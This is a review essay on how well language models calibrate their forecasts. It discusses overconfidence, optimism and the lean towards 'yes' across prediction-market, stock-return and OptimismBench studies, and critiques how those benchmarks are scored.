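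The psychologist Don Moore, who co-wrote Michael and colleagues' paper, designed two studies in 2026 that directly compare overconfidence in people and language models. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026), people and models assign probabilities to the possible answers, and a distribution narrower than the true one counts as overprecision. In a later study, listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform as *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, both groups guess how other people answered survey questions, then estimate their own and others' performance, which provides measures of all three kinds of overconfidence. The platform invited outsiders to predict the later study's results until 30 November 2026, before their release.

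### Two tests on prediction markets

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, supply many questions with clear outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a benchmark of 1,531 questions from the US exchange Kalshi. Nel tested five models on 300 of these questions, all resolved after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. The models had no search tools. Nel prompted them to give their reasoning, a yes-or-no answer, and their confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was "yes", and instructed them to be calibrated.

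Because 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who always said 40% would have scored 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 0.227. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433. Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident. Nel also concluded that extended reasoning made calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the largest ECE.

The comparison between models is doubtful, however, because some of them seem to have misread the instructions. GPT-5.2's accuracy and related statistics imply that it answered "no" to about 230 of the 300 questions, but it gave a number below 50 only once. It probably stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so that a confident and correct "no" counted as a 95% forecast of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "no" about 200 times and gave 42 numbers below 50. Claude's figures are consistent, with about 190 "no"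 answers and 177 numbers below 50. Average confidence in the favoured answer, which Nel also reports, largely avoids the problem:

| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Gap (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 (highest reasoning) | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 0.395 |
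| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 |

All five models still look overconfident, but by 4.5 to 16 points, and GPT-5.2 no longer stands out. This test therefore provides little support for the claim that reasoning harms calibration.

A larger analysis from September 2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), drew 3,000 questions in nine subject areas from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. It asked four Claude models and two older Qwen models for a probability, giving them only the question. On questions resolved after 30 June 2025, always stating the base rate scored about 0.216, where lower is better. The Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, which is 11% to 15% better. The larger Qwen model scored 0.210, not reliably better than the base rate, and the smaller one did worse than the base rate, at 0.234.

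Newer Claude models did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions. Scores varied much more by subject than by model. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, though some of that gap may come from how evenly "yes" and "no" outcomes were split. Sonnet 4.6 did not beat the older models even though its training data extend to January 2026 and may include some of the outcomes, which would have given it an advantage.

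### Calibration of frontier models in 2026

Whether a model looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. One set asked for a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they had already reached, and for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. For the one-year margin, the models' confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%; for the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Their confidence varied less than the difficulty did, so, like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

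*Beyond Confidence* (2026) also found larger gaps on harder tasks. Claude's confidence was 2.5 points too low on standard tasks and 19.6 points too high on hard ones. GPT's confidence was too high on both, by 10.8 and 37.2 points respectively. All 12 models in the study were overconfident on the hard tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6's results differ widely between tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. It tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the best Brier score, 0.103, which was about the same as the score of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Guessing at random and stating 25%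 confidence each time would have scored 0.1875, and five models did worse.

The same model, Opus 4.6, was badly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, computes a calibration error from the models' stated confidence. In its February 2026 figures, reported in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, the model answered 34% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 46 points. This measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but with so few correct answers, the error almost certainly reflects overconfidence. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of it, since an outside review suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect.

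These tests concern a model's confidence in its own answers. When recent models forecast events, they often give probabilities that are too low. All four models in Fezzi's October 2026 data, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, gave average probabilities of trial completion that were 4 to 10 points too low. However, they could identify 43% to 69% of the trials by registry number from the design alone, so these were not pure forecasts. The four agents in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) were also underconfident about their favoured results. Like earlier models, recent ones are overconfident on very hard problems, such as the open conjectures, but it is no longer safe to assume that their forecasts are overconfident.

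### Recalibration

If a forecaster's errors follow a regular pattern, a formula can correct them afterwards. Platt scaling converts a probability p to log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), then multiplies by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability. A value of a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, which corrects hedging, and a value below 1 pulls them towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. Adding b moves all forecasts in the same direction, so it can correct a tendency to forecast too high or too low. Researchers usually fit a and b to questions whose outcomes they already know.

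*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system developed at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research a question separately, and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements and searches for evidence to settle them. The supervisor replaces the average of the ten forecasts only if it is highly confident in its revision. The system then applies Platt scaling with the slope *a* fixed at √3 (about 1.73) and the intercept *b* at zero.

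A forecast of 70% has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 0.847. Multiplying this by 1.73 gives 1.47, which corresponds to odds of 4.34 and a probability of 81%. The same calculation changes 60% to 67% and 30% to 19%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

On 498 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, this correction lowered the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Alur and colleagues took the value √3 from earlier research to avoid fitting it to the test questions. When they fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so a correction learned on one set may work less well on another.

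The correction helps only if the forecasts are too cautious. Moving a forecast from 60% to 67% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 63.5% of the time, which is the midpoint. The correction makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse. It also leaves the order of forecasts unchanged, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. With b at zero, it can't remove a general lean towards "yes" or "no".

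Fezzi fitted both numbers, using half of the trials to correct the other half. Claude Opus 5.5's average forecast rose from 65.8% to 75.5%, almost exactly the true rate, and its Brier score improved from 0.101 to 0.091. DeepSeek, which gave extreme answers, improved more, from 0.223 to 0.148. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of forecasting tournaments on the website Metaculus, found that Platt scaling improved automated forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It also found that higher-scoring entrants more often set upper and lower limits on their forecasts, which reduces the penalty when a model confidently misreads a question.

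### Post-training and calibration

The idea that post-training harms calibration goes back to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's token probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but the match was much worse after post-training. This result covers only token probabilities, so it doesn't show how well calibrated either version would have been if asked to state a probability in its answer.

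In later work, Fezzi cites research that traces overconfidence to reward models, the programs that grade answers during post-training, because they give confident replies higher scores. Michael and colleagues similarly suggest that if people prefer confident answers, training on their ratings may teach a model to sound confident.

Alur and colleagues suspect that the same kind of training causes the opposite fault, making models hedge towards 50%. They cite a model that put the chance of a swimming record standing at 98%, then lowered it to 97%, partly because Wikipedia might change. But they did not compare versions with and without this training, and averaging forecasts could also produce hedging. Suppose two agents start from 50%, find independent evidence, and each correctly arrive at 70%. Their combined evidence justifies about 84%, but their average is still 70%. In Alur and colleagues'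 data, the median forecasts of leading human forecasters were also too close to 50%, although these people had not been trained on user ratings. A multiplier of 1.72 would have improved those median forecasts most.

Post-training can also improve calibration when it rewards accurate forecasts. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to train an open Qwen model on about 2,100 forecasting questions. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any frontier model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5.

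Training models to reason may also help. On the age-at-death questions, the five reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' study had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six chat models. The two groups also differ in size and age, so reasoning may not be the only cause. ffrench-Constant and colleagues varied only how much GPT-5 reasoned. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, so more reasoning helped only up to the standard setting.

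## Comparing forecasts of good and bad outcomes with what happened

Once the outcomes are known, a researcher can measure optimism directly with the signed error, which is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. An optimist's signed error is positive for desirable events and negative for undesirable ones, so the researcher calculates it separately for each group.

### Optimism and the lean towards "yes"

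Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 questions like "Will this drug work?" and 100 like "Will war break out?", and 30% of the events in each group happen.

| Questions | Share that happened | Yes-leaning forecaster | Optimistic forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the drug work? | 30% | 45% (error +15) | 45% (error +15) |
| Will war break out? | 30% | 45% (error +15) | 15% (error −15) |

On the drug questions alone, the two forecasters are identical. The first shows acquiescence (a lean towards "yes"), so it looks optimistic about drugs and pessimistic about war. With both errors in hand, a researcher can separate the two tendencies:

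optimism = [error(good) − error(bad)] / 2

lean towards "yes" = [error(good) + error(bad)] / 2

If a model's forecasts were on average 12 points too high for good events and 4 points too high for bad ones, that would mean an 8-point lean towards "yes" on both, plus 4 points of optimism, which raises forecasts of good events and lowers forecasts of bad ones.

The formulas work best when good and bad events are about equally common. Suppose 80% of the good events and 10% of the bad ones happen, and a cautious forecaster moves every probability halfway to 50%. Its forecasts average 65% and 30%, so its errors are −15 and +20 points. The first formula then gives 17.5 points of pessimism, even though the forecaster treated good and bad events alike. Similarly, pessimism, hedging or a bias towards "no" could each explain why the models' forecasts of completion were too low for Fezzi's cancer trials.

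Chance variation in the outcomes also limits precision. With 100 questions in each group and 30% of events happening, the optimism figure has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Using 400 questions in each group would halve it. Cho and Koshiyama ask paired questions about success and failure in the same scenario. This method doesn't need outcomes, but without them it can't show which of the two forecasts is wrong.

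### Desirable for whom?

Which outcomes count as good can depend on whose side the forecaster takes. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) studied Polymarket questions about whether territory would change hands in a war. Only three of 65 such markets resolved "yes". Models without access to news overestimated the chance of capture by 2.0 percentage points on average. English-language news raised this to 3.4 points, close to the market's 3.5. This error is optimistic for the attacker and pessimistic for the defender. It may reflect neither optimism nor pessimism, since any forecaster that avoids probabilities near zero will overpredict events this rare.

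A rising share price is bad for someone who plans to buy next month, so people can disagree about which outcomes are good. Researchers can reduce this disagreement by stating whose interests count and labelling each question's outcomes as good or bad before they see any forecasts. Most studies of financial forecasts implicitly use the interests of someone who already owns the shares.

### Forecasts of stock returns

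In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 500 randomly chosen combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. They gave the model five to ten years of monthly returns for "a financial asset", leaving out its name so that the model could not recall the answer. They asked for the next month's expected return, a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

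GPT-4o's 485 usable forecasts averaged 2.0% a month. The past returns in the prompts averaged 1.38%, and the returns that followed averaged 1.12%. The forecasts were therefore optimistic by 0.62 percentage points relative to the past returns and by 0.88 points relative to the outcomes. Only the first gap was statistically significant. The second had a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The study's first version, from 2024, used 10,000 stock-months and found a similar gap, 2.2% against 1.15%, which was highly significant. Chen and colleagues later cut the sample to test more variations of the prompt. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so both samples contain fewer independent outcomes than their sizes suggest.

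Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative, so part of the excess comes from the model rarely predicting losses. Its forecasts were also most optimistic for stocks with poor past performance. When the prompt asked instead for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the mean answer was 4.11% a month, which compounds to about 62% a year.

The range between the low and high figures should have contained 80% of the returns, but it contained 69.3%. A range taken from the historical data would have contained 78.0%. More returns exceeded the high figure (19.3%) than fell below the low one (11.4%). The 2024 version described the forecasts as "pessimistic about outliers" because both figures were lower than the historical data implied. In the latest version, the low figures are about right and only the high ones are clearly too low.

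So the same answers were too optimistic about the average and too pessimistic about large gains. GPT-4o in effect gave a 10% chance to a return above its high figure, but this happened almost twice as often. A forecaster can make both errors at once because stock returns are skewed, with many modest results and a few very large gains. Whether the study shows optimism therefore depends partly on whether one scores the average forecast or the high one.

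The optimism also depends on how the prompt displays past performance. When Chen and colleagues replaced the numbers with a bar chart of returns, the forecasts were again above the historical average. With a line chart of prices, they were well below it. Forecasts from the two charts differed by 1.76 points a month, nearly three times the original 0.62-point excess. When the prompt advised the model to reason step by step, use a statistical model or avoid human biases, the forecasts were still 0.56 to 0.87 points above the historical average.

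### Extrapolation from recent returns

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the task from 1,283 weekly contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by expected return. The model received the previous 12 weeks of returns. Returns from the most recent week influenced its rankings more than ten times as much as returns from the week before, compared with about three times for the human contestants. Actual returns tended to reverse the following week, so the part of the rankings that followed recent returns tended to predict the opposite of what happened.

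This result holds for more models than the optimism result does. o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a year of monthly US stock market returns and asked where the market would go in the next six months. Their forecasts followed recent returns about as closely as GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's forecasts followed recent returns even in simulated data where good months tended to follow bad ones. Providing a summary of the research on this error reduced the effect by about 30%. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) has since found the same pattern in monthly forecasts for individual stocks.

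Extrapolation can look like optimism. A forecaster that expects trends to continue will predict high returns after a good year and low returns after a bad one. Researchers therefore can't distinguish it from an optimist using only forecasts made in a rising market.

Newer models still predict stock gains more often than they occur. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) found that GLM-5.3, Claude-Fable-5 and GPT-5.6 predicted a gain in 69% to 70% of tasks, while 51% of the returns were positive. This gap of 18 or 19 points does not necessarily show optimism, because a predicted direction is not a probability. A forecaster that correctly gave every stock a 51% chance of rising would predict a gain every time. The size of the forecasts is also hard to interpret. The three models' typical forecast was 37% to 44% as large as the return that followed, but good forecasts of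 something so unpredictable should be smaller than the outcomes.

### Forecasts compared with people's expectations

Some studies compare models' forecasts with people's instead of with outcomes. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about long-term returns on US shares. Private investors in an earlier survey had expected 7.13% a year from the whole market and 5.20% from companies with good environmental and social records. The models expected those companies to do better than the market. They were more optimistic than the investors about such companies, but the comparison doesn't show whose forecasts are more accurate.

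The largest comparison of this kind is *CFOs Meet LLMs*, in which Graham and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to imitate chief financial officers (CFOs). Since 2002, a survey now run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks has asked CFOs to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The study took 6,075 answers given by CFOs of public companies up to 2025 and had the model predict each one three times.

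Each prompt told the model to play a particular executive on a particular date. It gave the person's name and job, and whatever the survey had recorded about the company, such as its industry, revenue, number of employees and credit rating. The model could search the web but was told to ignore anything later than the survey. If the executive had answered before, the prompt also included up to 12 of their earlier ratings, along with the model's earlier predictions for that person.

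The model's ratings averaged 56.6, compared with 60.1 for the executives, and explained 27% of the variation in the executives' answers. Most of this came from including each executive's history of earlier ratings in the prompt. On a fixed set of 3,594 answers, the model's ratings explained about 10% of the variation when the prompt had the company profile and web search but no history, 31% when it had only the history, and 38% when it had everything. Among first-time respondents in the same quarter, the model gave nearly the same rating to everyone, and its ratings had about 25% of the spread in the executives' ratings.

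The gap of 3.5 points doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is pessimistic. Graham and colleagues state that they did not set out to test how well the model predicts the economy or company results. An optimism rating of 60 can't be checked against an outcome, and the executives may be too hopeful. The researchers also prompted the model to treat a person's past answers as a guide to that person's "optimism bias", so a successful imitation would reproduce the bias. The study measures how well a model can predict someone else's optimism, which is a different skill from forecasting without optimism.

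Moving models' forecasts closer to human forecasts can make them less accurate. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models predicted companies' earnings per share from their official filings. On average, their forecasts ranked slightly low, at the 43rd percentile of professional analysts' forecasts. When the prompt included the analysts' consensus, the average rose to the 54th percentile, but the forecasts were further from the reported earnings.

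### The model and everyone else

Weinstein's original method, which asked students to compare their own prospects with their classmates', has a counterpart for language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in business scenarios. The optimism test described a good or bad situation and asked the model how likely an unspecified person was to face it and, in a separate request, how likely the model itself was. A model counted as optimistic if it rated itself more likely than that person to face the good situations or less likely to face the bad ones.

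The score was the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so it could range from −1 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.14 for optimism, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier. Because the score is relative, the same gap produces a larger score for rare situations than for common ones. Answers of 10% and 20% score 0.5, while answers of 80% and 90% score 0.11.

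More fundamentally, the test has no correct answer. A student has some real chance of having a heart attack or getting a good job, but it's hard to say what it would mean for a language model to face a failed product launch. The model may be answering as an imagined manager, or as software that few such misfortunes can affect. If it is answering as software, a lower estimate for itself would be reasonable.

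*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that all the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people. Several, including GPT-4o, also showed the better-than-average effect, a form of overplacement. This also has to be checked against outcomes before it counts as a bias, since a model that claims to make fewer errors than the average person may be correct. Both studies used models that are now at least two generations old. Evidence on current models comes mostly from tasks where models predict their own success and researchers then check the result.

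### Learning from good and bad surprises

A forecaster could also become optimistic by changing its estimates more after good news than after bad news. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, does this. The prompt described casinos with two slot machines each, and each machine paid either 50 cents or nothing. On each of 96 visits, the model chose a machine and then saw the result.

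Schubert and colleagues then fitted a standard psychological model of learning to the choices. If V is the current estimate of a machine's payout and r is the latest payout, the new estimate is

V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α sets how far each surprise moves the estimate. The study fitted one rate for payouts above the estimate, 0.87, and another for payouts below it, 0.10. With these rates, a 50-cent win would raise an estimate of 25 cents to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5. If a machine paid out one time in four, a learner with these rates would on average value it at about 37 cents, three times its true average payout of 12.5.

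In one further experiment, the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid, and the model learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news. This effect and the model's lean towards good news about its chosen machine both favour the choice already made, so confirmation bias describes them better than optimism. In another experiment, the prompt said that someone else had played, and the lean towards good news disappeared: a single learning rate for good and bad surprises fitted best.

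The lopsided learning may not be a mistake. Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks purely to earn as much as possible in such games, and the networks developed the same pattern, possibly because a player who has found a good machine does well to ignore an occasional loss. The learning rates are also inferred from choices, as nobody asked Claude what it expected a machine to pay. A model that simply tended to repeat its last choice would look much like one that ignores bad news.

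Cho and Koshiyama cite CogBench, a later benchmark that used the method to measure the same asymmetry in 35 models. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found the opposite asymmetry in medicine, where a model's estimates are easier to observe. The study gave models new, equally strong evidence that a patient was getting worse or better. Bad news moved the estimated risk 4.8 percentage points more than good news when the evidence was subtle, and 19.7 points more when it was strong.

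Part of this gap could be arithmetic, because a risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. The study therefore divided each change by the largest possible change in that direction, so a rise of 40 points and a fall of 10 from 20% would count as equal. With strong evidence, bad news still had the larger effect in 67% of cases and good news in 27%. The two studies are compatible, since the patient's condition didn't result from the model's choice. But together they make it hard to claim that language models in general learn more from good news. The strong reaction to a patient's decline may also reflect the justified emphasis on missed emergencies in medical writing.

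### What can imitate optimism

An unlucky period can make a sound forecaster look optimistic. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily "Buy" and "Sell" calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When none of the three answered "Hold" on a stock, they all said "Buy" about 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a fall. Calls that are nearly all "Buy" are right about as often as stocks rise, and these were right only seven to nine percentage points more often than that. Between 7 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares lost 47% and the Nasdaq-100 index lost 20%. The same habit of buying would have looked much better if the study had stopped in September. Including 24 stocks does little to reduce the effect of an unlucky period, because one sell-off hit many of them at once.

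A trend in the training data can also make a model look optimistic. If 60% of the shares in its training data rose in a typical year, the model may reasonably forecast that 60% will rise next year. If only 45% do, the forecast is 15 points too high, even if the model has no preference for good news. One way to check for this is to include bad trends, such as rising debt or crime. A model that only projects the past will expect these to continue, while an optimistic model will expect them to ease.

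Question selection can push the error in either direction. Suppose a model gives every new company a 40% chance of success, and 40% of them do succeed. If the researcher draws the questions from companies that are still trading, 60% of those may be successes, and the model will look 20 points too pessimistic. Zhang notes that the list of stocks in *Unanimously Bullish* has this kind of survivor bias. Prediction markets have a different bias, because people open them on striking possibilities that usually don't happen, as the 62 failed forecasts of territorial capture illustrate.

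Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes much of the problem, because an unlucky year or an odd set of questions affects both signed errors equally. On the war questions, for example, the models without news put the chance of capture 1.5 points lower than Polymarket's traders did, and this difference does not depend on what happened in the war. However, the comparison shows only which forecaster is more optimistic, and both may be too optimistic.

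## Asking for the chance of success and the chance of failure

Measuring optimism against outcomes requires known outcomes, but those of many everyday predictions are never recorded. Cho and Koshiyama designed the benchmark OptimismBench to measure optimism without them. They ask a model for the chance that something will succeed and, in a separate request, for the chance that it will fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, a rule known as additivity. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a departure from this rule as optimism or pessimism.

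### How OptimismBench works

The main test has 60 short scenarios, ten each about study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but finds some topics less familiar than others. The model is given this text and asked for either the chance that the student passes or the chance that the student does not pass. It must reply with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning. It is also instructed to estimate the probability regardless of whether the outcome is good or bad.

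Cho and Koshiyama wrote the scenarios so that reasonable estimates would lie between 20% and 80%. They also reviewed the wording of any pair whose answers missed 100 by more than 20 points on average across the models. Sixteen models answered every question repeatedly. The analysis leaves out answers of exactly 50, which Cho and Koshiyama treat as refusals, although keeping them would have changed no model's score by more than 1.3 points. The score for a scenario is

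Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and a model's score is the average over all scenarios. The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the answer about failure. Cho and Koshiyama read a positive Skew as optimism because the model's direct estimate of success is then higher than the implied one.

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. The only negative scores were −5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. Most of the 95% confidence intervals extended two to three points on either side of the score, and none included zero.

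The scores barely depend on language. Cho and Koshiyama tested 17 models in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and each model's score kept the same sign in all six. The standard deviation was 7.2 points across models in the same language, but only 1.5 points across languages for the same model. Whatever skew measures, it therefore seems to be a stable property of a model.

### The effect of post-training

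Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with their post-trained versions:

| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
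| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama describe the Qwen change as a compression of bias, but Skew moved further from zero in two of the five models. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more.

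The direction of change is consistent within each family, but models in a family share much of their post-training, so five Qwen models aren't five independent tests. Some of the base scores are also hard to interpret. A model that answered 33% to every question would have a Skew of −34, almost the same as the smallest Llama base model's. The two Llama-3.1 base models gave readable answers only 58% to 63% of the time. The comparison shows that post-training can greatly change what a model's paired answers add up to, but whether it changes optimism depends on what Skew measures.

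### What the formula measures

Without the brackets, the formula becomes

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Skew stays the same when the two answers are swapped, so it can't depend on which outcome is the good one. Four pairs of answers illustrate the problem. The last column gives the midpoint between the direct and the implied chance of success, which is a reasonable summary of the two answers.

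| Success | Failure | Skew | Benchmark's reading | Midpoint for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | −15 | pessimistic | 77.5% |
| 15% | 70% | −15 | pessimistic | 22.5% |
| 60% | 55% | +15 | optimistic | 52.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | neutral | 80% |

A model that gives a company a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure gets the same score as one that reverses these numbers. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example of a distortion that ordinary measures miss is a startup given the 70/15 pair, but their formula classifies this pair as pessimism. A forecast of 80% success and 20% failure scores zero even if the true chance of success is 50% and the forecast is therefore 30 points too optimistic.

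The formulas for optimism and for a lean towards "yes" in the previous section explain why this happens. If the true chance of success is t, the errors in the two answers are P(success) − t and P(failure) − (100 − t). Half their sum is the lean towards "yes", and t cancels out of it:

lean towards "yes" = [P(success) + P(failure) − 100] / 2 = Skew / 2.

Half their difference is optimism, and t remains:

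optimism = midpoint for success − t.

Skew is therefore exactly twice the lean towards "yes". It can be calculated without knowing the outcomes because it leaves out the part of the error that would show optimism. A positive value means the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names, which is what acquiescence would produce.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret Skew more carefully than they named it. They define it as a measure of internal consistency, advise readers to compare scores between models instead of treating them as distances from the truth, and note that they have no human results for comparison. An advantage of testing additivity is that hedging doesn't affect Skew, though it can look like pessimism when researchers score forecasts against outcomes. A cautious model that moves every answer halfway to 50% would change 80/20 to 65/35, which still adds up to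 100.

### Success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama also compare each answer with 50 separately. In their scheme, classical optimism means a success estimate above 50 and a failure estimate below 50, and pessimism means the reverse. They report both averages for six models, from a pilot with five runs:

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Midpoint for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
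| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

None of the six meets the definition of classical optimism. GPT-5.4-mini inflates both answers, and Cho and Koshiyama themselves conclude that its score does not come from directional optimism. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro have success estimates below 50 and failure estimates above it, so they count as pessimists under the scheme but as optimists by their positive Skew. Sonnet's answers are both below 50. Its midpoint is about the same as Haiku's and slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so it is no more pessimistic than these two supposedly optimistic models.

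The split therefore undermines the original interpretation. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet judges risks almost accurately but underestimates opportunities. This assumes that the correct answer is 50%, but nothing in the scenarios shows that half of these students, shops and exercise routines succeed. If 60% of them succeeded, Sonnet's failure estimate of 48.9% would be nearly nine points too high.

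### What the controls can detect

As a control, the benchmark includes 15 questions that state the probability or make it easy to calculate, such as an admission rate of 25% or the chance of drawing a heart. Every model had a Skew of zero on these. Cho and Koshiyama infer that the bias arises only when a model has to form its own estimate. But a model can answer the admission question by copying 25 and the rejection question by subtracting 25 from 100. The control rules out a failure of simple arithmetic, but an optimistic model and one that leans towards yes would both pass it, so it can't show which bias affects the other questions.

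In another test, GPT-5.4 was told that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and was asked to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. Cho and Koshiyama compare this drop with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that about two thirds of the bias remained. But the two quantities aren't directly comparable, because Skew would fall by seven points if both answers fell by 3.5.

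A model that followed the warning correctly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure. If the two changes were equal in size, Skew would stay the same. A positive Skew after the warning is therefore not evidence that the model is still optimistic.

The same cancellation affects a test in which Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of good or bad news to each scenario. Good news raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and bad news lowered them by 7 to 10, but GPT-5.4's Skew stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative. A sensible forecaster who learns that the student has solved several practice questions will raise their estimate for passing and lower their estimate for failing by the same amount, so the sum will not change, however optimistic the forecaster is.

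### Recommendations and salience

In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to two other kinds of rating. For the recommendation score, the models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative. For the salience score, they rated how significant the opportunities and the risks were. All seven models had positive salience scores, from +16.2 to +42.3. Six had negative recommendation scores, from −13.2 to −69.6, and the seventh, Mistral Large, scored +5.5. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as optimism about opportunities combined with caution about action, and conclude that a model's bias depends on the task.

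These ratings don't have to add up to 100. A new business can have both important opportunities and important risks, and ratings of 75 and 65 would give a score of +40. An adviser can also be unenthusiastic about both options. In one scenario, the options are for a council to approve a bike-lane plan or postpone it for further study, but the council could also reject the plan.

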